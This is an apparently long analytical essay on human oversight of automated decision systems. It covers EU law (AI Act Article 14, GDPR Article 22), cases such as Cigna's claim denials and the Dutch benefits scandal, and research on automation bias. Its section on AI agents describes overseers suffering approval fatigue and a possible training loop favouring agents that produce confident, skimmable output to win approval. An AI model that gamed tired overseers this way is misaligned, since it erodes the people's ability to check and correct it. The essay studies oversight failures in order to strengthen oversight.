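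Article 26 partly fills the gaps by requiring the organisation that uses a system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency could reasonably read "support" to include time, but the Act sets no minimum. Bauer also points out that regulators can't easily observe whether an overseer is able to override a system. They can see that the agency appointed and trained someone, but that is poor evidence of what the person can do with a difficult file when short of time.

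### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it is based "solely" on automated processing. The right therefore depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires somebody who is prepared and able to correct the system.

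The difference is smaller in practice than the wording suggests. Guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 says a token review doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But meaningful review lets an organisation avoid the restriction in Article 22, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight of every high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision.

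In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. Had the Court agreed, credit agencies could have avoided Article 22, leaving applicants to deal with lenders that might know little about the algorithm.

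The case was about private credit, so applying it to benefits would take some further argument. The benefits agency is still at risk, because a court could use the same reasoning to treat the system's recommendation as the real decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. A court would also need to know how caseworkers reach their decisions, because the system's refusals are right 98% of the time and a perfect caseworker would therefore approve 98% of them.

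### A reviewer doesn't make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't escape the AI Act's high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to Data Protection Report's legal commentary *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). On this reading, a supplier that has a person review each output may still have to meet the Act's high-risk duties.

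Bauer summarises the draft more narrowly, saying that a system stays in the high-risk class if its reviewer can't in fact overturn its output. This might imply that a reviewer who can overturn it would take the system out of that class. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* gives a broader reading, in which human involvement doesn't affect classification because it can't change the system's purpose. The sentence that Data Protection Report quotes supports this reading. The person's role may still help a provider show that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which is one of the Act's exceptions.

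If a reviewer can't overturn any decisions, the system therefore remains high-risk, and the supplier has probably breached Article 14 too. Under the American guidance on federal hiring, by contrast, independent human review can generally remove a use from the high-impact category. The European rule seems harder to abuse because the classification doesn't depend on how carefully officials read files.

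The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a page by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even once adopted, the guidelines won't be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

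### Authority and time in Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the profile determined which kinds of help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get much less help than the others.

Clerks had the power to change a profile, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons it gave included lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective.

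A rate that low more plausibly means that clerks disagreed with some results and let them stand than that the software was nearly always right. Job centres criticised the system, and a short questionnaire is unlikely to have judged more than 99% of people's prospects correctly. On Sterz and colleagues' definition, the clerks had causal power because they could change a result, but the organisation had discouraged them from doing so.

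Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have specified what data it collected in an act of parliament instead of a ministerial regulation. The government abolished profiling in 2019. The ruling was about the legal basis for collecting data, so the tribunal didn't decide whether the clerks' oversight had been adequate.

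### Cigna's doctors and the time per claim

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the tests and treatments on a claim with the diagnoses it would cover them for. When the two didn't match, the program put the claim on a list for one of the company's doctors to refuse. ProPublica reported in March 2023, citing internal documents, that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he and his colleagues signed refusals in batches without opening the files.

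At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours. Five minutes on each would have required 25,000 hours, or roughly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors had the medical training and the formal authority to approve a claim. In theory they also had access to patients' records, but 1.2 seconds was too short to open and read one.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Both points are relevant, but a patient whose insurer refuses a claim after treatment can still be left with the bill. The question about the reviewer is also the same whether the recommendation comes from a list of codes or a language model.

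Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, without finding that the company had broken the law. Since January 2025, a separate California law has required a qualified clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary and to consider the patient's own clinical history. This is better than merely requiring a doctor's signature, although the law doesn't specify how long the clinician should take.

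### Missing reasons in the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official who received a high-scoring application got no information about why the score was high. The official therefore could not tell whether the reason was an odd invoice or a parent's nationality. The model did score applicants without Dutch citizenship as a higher risk.

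Officials could ask parents for documents, and the authority could stop payments while it investigated. But officials weren't given the reasons for a suspicion, so they couldn't test it. An official who had seen nationality listed as a factor might have objected, or at least given it less weight. An official who saw only the score could easily have assumed something was wrong and kept looking until they found a form with a missing signature.

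Better information would not have prevented the whole scandal, because the authority also demanded that parents repay an entire year's benefit over small mistakes, and for years the courts accepted this. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent. In late 2021, the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

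Agencies that buy AI systems may have trouble getting reasons for the systems' decisions. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at a bank to study systems that screen job applicants using another company's language model (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). The model's developer may not give the supplier of such a system the technical details it needs, so the supplier can't pass them on, and the employer may struggle to oversee the system. An employer can ask for this information before signing the contract, when it still has some bargaining power.

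### Competence and motive

Competence can be the easiest need for an organisation to overlook, because it may assume that anyone with the right job title is competent. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers may need expertise in the task itself, such as diagnosing a disease, to recognise when a system is wrong. A caseworker who has always handled monthly wages may know the software well but still misjudge a courier's irregular income. Practice on claims with known mistakes could help, as could sending couriers' claims to colleagues who understand irregular earnings.

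Motive depends heavily on how the organisation designs the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also make sure an AI system treats applicants fairly. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. The benefits agency would create a similar conflict if it asked a team leader who has a target for clearing claims to also review the refusals.

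Requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, approving becomes the easy choice. The agency could ask for a short reason with every decision. It could also tell caseworkers what happened to claims after an appeal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that people are more likely to have the right intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying. Approving refusals all day without ever hearing how they turned out is unlikely to be either.

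### Savings that depend on fast review

Organisations usually buy these systems to save money, and careful review uses up the saving. If it takes an hour to decide a claim properly, the agency needs more than five full-time caseworkers to review its 10,000 refusals. At 11 minutes each, it needs one. A manager who justified the purchase by cutting those posts to one has left no money for proper oversight, and may not realise it until a caseworker asks for more time.

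Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains the problem in terms of marginal cost. Producing one more decision with AI may cost very little, but holding someone to account for it usually means examining that particular case, which costs about as much as before. Organisations then tend to use human review to keep up the appearance of responsibility. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar doubt about American policymakers' approach to government AI, in which a person in the loop is quickly becoming the standard safeguard.

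Targets can make this worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity goals that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An agency can discourage caseworkers from reading files without telling them to stop, simply by publishing a weekly table of claims cleared per person, because those who read carefully will appear at the bottom.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

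A later court case shows why the idea is useful and where it can mislead. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of drivers, who had to watch a car that usually needed no help.

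Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, a caseworker who has too little time and can't see the payslip isn't responsible for a wrongful refusal, even though her name is on the letter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a similar warning from the legal scholar Melanie Fink that Article 14 could turn the overseer into a "liability sponge" for failures they can't realistically prevent.

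Overseers may recognise when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without such a choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. An agency that makes caseworkers sign decisions to encourage care may therefore make them less careful if they have no meaningful choice.

Misplaced blame also removes a reason to repair the system. If the agency treats each wrongful refusal as one caseworker's carelessness, it can retrain her and close the matter. The software that misreads payslips will keep making the same mistake for whoever takes over her files.

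### When agents outpace their overseers

AI agents make the shortage of time much worse, because each case has more steps to check. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its system with an agent that takes 12 steps per claim, such as opening documents, searching records and writing to employers. At 400 claims a day, that is 4,800 steps. A caseworker who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 13 hours to check them all.

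*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make oversight worse. Users must pursue their own goals while approving the agent's actions, checking its facts and anticipating harm. Repeated permission requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Prolonged use may also wear down the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

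The researchers also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce more of it. This prediction is plausible, but their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure the loop in any working system.

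Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a plan is under way. People may well adapt by working out which requests they can approve without reading, which is the behaviour the researchers are worried about. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but a log can't help an overseer who has too little time to read it. The third is that developers will eventually make AI systems trustworthy enough to need no oversight. The researchers reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

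Some of their remedies are fairly cheap. An organisation can limit what an agent may do without permission, so that overseers get fewer but more important requests. It can also group related actions for review, bar people from giving approvals they benefit from, and drop volume targets. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that while one action awaits permission, the software should identify the actions that don't depend on it and let them continue. At the benefits agency, a refusal could wait for a caseworker while the agent collected documents for other claims. Managers would then have less reason to cut the number of actions that need approval.

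These measures don't remove the conflict between oversight and autonomy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that real-time oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed, and that it may be too late to stop an agent or reverse its work once it has acted. Where oversight is possible, the effort it takes can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that the agent works by itself. Baum and Laux suggest that it may be more realistic to set limits on agents in advance and revise those limits after inspecting how the agents behave.

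### Watching over the whole system

If people can't check every action, it may be better for them to watch for patterns. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many results together and can retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce laws and contracts. Ben Green went further after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight. According to Sterz and colleagues, he called for institutions to oversee these systems, and for evidence that people can do the job before any rule relies on them.

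The benefits agency example shows what systemic oversight can achieve. About 500 of the agency's 10,000 refusals go to people with irregular earnings, and 150 of those are wrong. Spread over a year and several caseworkers, these mistakes would look unrelated. If an analyst had 20 of the 500 refusals decided afresh, about six would be found wrong. Even if the people checking them missed half the errors, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

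The agency could then have a caseworker spend a full hour on each of the 500, which would take 500 hours and could correct up to 150 wrongful refusals. Signing off all 10,000 at 11 minutes each would occupy one caseworker for the whole year, and would correct 100 if she caught half the errors. Systemic oversight does better here because the errors are concentrated in one group and the analyst looked there. If the 200 errors were spread evenly, a check of 20 refusals would find no errors about two times in three.

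Systemic oversight also comes too late for some people. A review of last month's refusals may lead the agency to reopen a claim, but it can't undo the month the claimant spent without money for rent. It may also miss someone whose circumstances are unlike anyone else's, because her case isn't part of a pattern. A careful individual check still seems worth the time when a refusal would remove someone's only income. For most other decisions, an hour spent investigating patterns is likely to protect more people than an hour spent signing off individual cases.

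Someone who oversees the whole system needs the same five things as a caseworker, and power may be the hardest to get. In March 2017, nearly four years before the Dutch government resigned, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. She had the information and competence to see the problem, but the people with the power to act on her advice set it aside.

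## Why people miss the system's errors

A caseworker with the original payslip, a full hour and the authority to reverse a refusal can still approve a refusal that is wrong. People are often worse at checking an answer that is already on the screen than at deciding the claim themselves. Psychologists first studied this problem in pilots using autopilots. More recently, researchers have looked for it in radiologists, other doctors and teachers reviewing what they believed was advice from AI.

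### Accepting the system's answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to refuse someone who qualifies. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as when one of the benefits agency's 800 wrong payments goes out unqueried.

Approving whatever the system recommends is usually sensible. If an agency's system recommends 10,000 refusals and 200 are wrongful, a caseworker who approves them all will be right 98% of the time with no effort, but she will miss every wrongful refusal.

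Doctors were making such mistakes well before language models. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people recruited online predicted how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's. The participants weren't judges, so the result is only a rough guide to what happens in court.

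Expertise helps people catch a system's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

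| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so these differences overstate the harm from wrong ones. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time probably wouldn't stay in use for long. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group made a mistake more than half the time, either by following it or in some other way.

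People use the system's advice without being forced to. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

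Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

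The trial shows that doctors who are free to ignore bad advice may follow it anyway. It can't show whether they would have done better without any recommendations, because all of them received some.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, even after finding reasons to move away from it. People can also anchor on another person's answer, so researchers need to compare the two cases to find out whether AI makes anchoring worse.

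Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made this comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithm, and then asked what mark the pupil deserved.

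| | Distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an algorithm had made it. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics and location, the estimated difference is 0.3 points, or 22%, which is the paper's headline figure. When a mark was too lenient, believing that an algorithm had given it made no clear difference.

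The wrong mark had a much larger effect than the label. The original mark was three points off, and teachers' final marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average, even though the list showed the right answer. Changing the label to "colleague" would have removed only a small part of that error.

The result for harsh errors is the most worrying for a benefits agency, because wrongly refusing someone benefits is a harsh error. Caseworkers may be more willing to accept a refusal from a computer than from a colleague. However, the teachers were answering a survey in return for a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real pupil's mark depended on their answers.

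The paper's explanation is less convincing. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the difference to teachers who thought the harsh algorithm was competent, but they report that teachers rated human markers as more able in both versions. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. The extra deference appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but an agency shouldn't assume that its most computer-literate caseworkers will be its best checkers.

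A label can also change how people interpret evidence they see later. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors treated patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had labelled each patient as more or less sensitive to the treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for the patients labelled more sensitive. In the second experiment, patients recovered at the same rate with or without treatment, and the doctors still thought it worked. The article calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair, because members of the public made similar mistakes in an earlier study by the same researchers. Similarly, a caseworker who has just read "no evidence of income" might take a quiet month in a courier's bank statement as confirmation.

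### Rare errors and failing attention

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the work they are worst at. They have to monitor a system that usually works and intervene when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Attention fades over a long run of similar files, however many errors they contain. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, therefore argue that hospitals can't rely on doctors' watchfulness alone and should design their systems to support it.

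Reviewers also check less when errors are rare, and they miss a larger share of them. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

People miss errors partly because they respond reasonably to the odds. Suppose a second employer's name appears in the file in 80% of wrongful refusals and 5% of correct ones. If 200 of 10,000 refusals were wrongful, a caseworker would find this clue in 160 wrongful refusals and 490 correct ones, so following it up would uncover an error about one time in four. If a better system made only 50 wrongful refusals in 10,000, she would find the clue in 40 wrongful refusals and about 498 correct ones, and following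 it up would uncover an error only one time in 13. After a dozen phone calls that found nothing, she might well stop following it up.

The next table illustrates the resulting paradox. It assumes that caseworkers review all 10,000 refusals and uses invented catch rates (the shares of wrong refusals they correct).

| | Present system | Better system | Better system after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
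| Wrong refusals | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected | 120 | 10 | 40 |
| Left standing | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| Refusals reviewed per correction | 83 | 1,000 | 250 |

Claimants do better under the better system, because only 40 wrongful refusals stand instead of 80. Even if caseworkers caught none of its errors, only 50 would stand, so the paradox is no reason to keep a worse system. But caseworkers now correct ten errors instead of 120 while reviewing the same number of files. If an update later raises the errors to 200 and caseworkers stay as inattentive as before, 160 people will lose money they are owed, twice as many as under the old system.

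Caseworkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reverse one correct refusal in 200, they add about 50 false overrides a year with either system. The 120 corrections they make with the present system outnumber these, but with the better system they would make five false overrides for every correction. Still, paying 50 people who don't qualify may be less harmful than refusing ten who do.

The fall from 60% to 20% is probably too steep. In Wolfe's experiment, the catch rate fell only from 93% to 70%, for a much larger change in how common the targets were. But his participants were looking for a tool they would recognise at once, and a misread income is harder to spot.

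### When a trusted system breaks down

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system that has been working well starts to fail. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

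With the AI's recommendations, participants classified 81% of the first ten cases correctly, fewer than the AI did alone. They classified 58% of the last ten correctly, while random guessing would average 50%. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation chose the right answer, so participants also caught 58% of the wrong recommendations.

Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level, but their confidence in those first answers fell. From the second block on, unaided answers were more accurate than those given with the AI's help. The participants may have started to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively, because they hadn't set out to test it.

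Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said so.

A real system would rarely fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice. Participants also couldn't examine the patient. But a system can easily be wrong every time for one group, such as people whose employer has just redesigned its payslips, while being accurate enough on other claims that caseworkers have no reason to worry.

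### Losing the skill to check

People who let a system do the work may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

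The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. It also does not show that the tool was bad for patients overall. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 trials, which found that AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones. Both findings could be true if patients benefit while the tool is on but receive worse care when it is off.

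The agency would find such a loss harder to notice. Its experienced caseworkers learned by deciding thousands of claims, but a new recruit who only reviews recommendations may never learn to work out a courier's income from four sets of records. Deciding some claims unaided each month would probably help experienced caseworkers keep this skill and recruits build it. This takes time, which managers would have to protect when queues are long.

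### When help for reviewers spreads the error

An agency might try to solve the problem by giving its reviewers an AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this in which 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

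The researchers compared people's unaided answers with their answers under two kinds of AI help. In the first, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers with short reasons, in random order and with no indication of confidence. In the second, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and left the uncertain parts to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed: the groups got 62.5% right without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's parts. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gains on the questions the models got right offset these losses in the average.

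The next table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how the answers shifted with Sonnet's help.

| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and Sonnet right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

An overseer is useful on the questions in the second row, but the figure in that row fell by almost half when people had help. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would have seen a fall of less than one percentage point.

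Offering alternatives didn't make people consider them carefully. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people. On questions about different cultures, however, it filled in 96% of the parts in advance, and people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

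Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate rounds and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so differences between the participants could explain some of the change. The participants were online workers, not trained caseworkers or doctors. Results also varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when groups of people should be treated differently, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. The assistants couldn't search the web for the factual questions, although the models used for comparison could. Even so, the pattern is a strong reason to measure people's accuracy separately on the cases the system gets wrong.

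### Which remedies help

According to Naito, having a system explain its answers has often failed to reduce automation bias. One likely reason is that a model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong.

Showing evidence without a verdict looks more promising. In a study of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. The agency's system could highlight the payslips and dates it used and hide its "refuse" recommendation until the caseworker has decided. Caseworkers would still need the whole file in case the system had missed a document.

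Warnings are easy to give and may do some good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of people warned about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how many errors there had been. Noticing some errors is also much easier than correcting a particular one. People in the study who followed the biased advice more also tended to find it more helpful, so staff praise for a system in a survey is poor evidence that they are checking it.

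Trained people can also miss a system's errors. The doctors in the 2025 Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the damage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other work suggesting that doctors may gain more from AI when they receive such training. Training seems worth providing, but an agency shouldn't treat a certificate as proof that someone catches errors.

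A more demanding remedy is to have the reviewer judge first, committing to an answer before seeing the system's. This should prevent anchoring and keep her thinking about the case, but it didn't improve performance in the heart-sound study. On the last ten recordings, 52% of final answers were right among people who had judged first, compared with 65% among those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and such an artificial final block, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it isn't enough if people can then abandon their own answer.

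In the same study, unaided answers held up while the revised ones got worse. The agency could therefore improve the process by recording a caseworker's first decision and sending any disagreement with the system to a second caseworker, who wouldn't know which answer came from the computer. At an hour per claim, independent decisions on 2,000 refusals would take 2,000 hours, plus the time to review disagreements, so this would make most sense for refusals that would remove somebody's only income. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may help people keep their skills, which could justify some of the time even if it caught no extra errors.

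Nudges have produced the most encouraging trial result so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. Doctors who saw these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

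The true benefit could therefore be anything from slight to large, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The traffic light also depends on the other models recognising the error. This is probably easier when researchers deliberately insert a serious mistake than when a model makes one that others would make too. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Gemini often failed on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. If the traffic light stays green for a shared error, caseworkers could trust that error more than they did before.

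### When people and AI do better together

People would sometimes do better if they deferred to machines more. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) says that doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. It describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored higher than either group. Reviewers who simply become more suspicious will catch more errors but also override more correct suggestions.

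Not every doctor who has an AI tool copies it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of doctors who did and didn't have the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't directly adopting the chatbot's assessments. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. The experiments with planted errors test that better, although they use far more errors than a clinic would normally see.

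*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, the kind that concern the agency. Most of these experiments used older systems, but newer studies of decisions give little reason to expect a very different average.

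People and AI together can beat either alone only if they make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which of them is right. They often do make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet got 65.3% of questions right by itself, and unaided people were right on another 12.7%, so a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would reach 78%. Telling which answer is right is much harder. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some combinations did help, but nobody could have relied on the gain in advance.

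People are better placed to catch a system's errors when they know something it doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, which can make agreement with the AI seem more reassuring than it is.

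Suppose a caseworker and the system, each starting from even odds, both judge a refusal to be 80% likely to be right. If their evidence were independent, their separate odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both were reading the same bad scan, their agreement would add almost nothing, and the right figure could still be near 80%. Phoning the courier's employers would be more useful than looking at the scan again, because it would give the caseworker evidence the system never had.

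Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. The agency could have caseworkers decide claims from people with irregular earnings without seeing the system's recommendation. Leaving refusals entirely to the system would be harder. It might save time that caseworkers now spend on ineffective checks, but Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions of this kind, and the 50 people whom even the better system wrongly refuses would be sent refusal letters without anyone having looked at their claims.

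## Testing whether the oversight works

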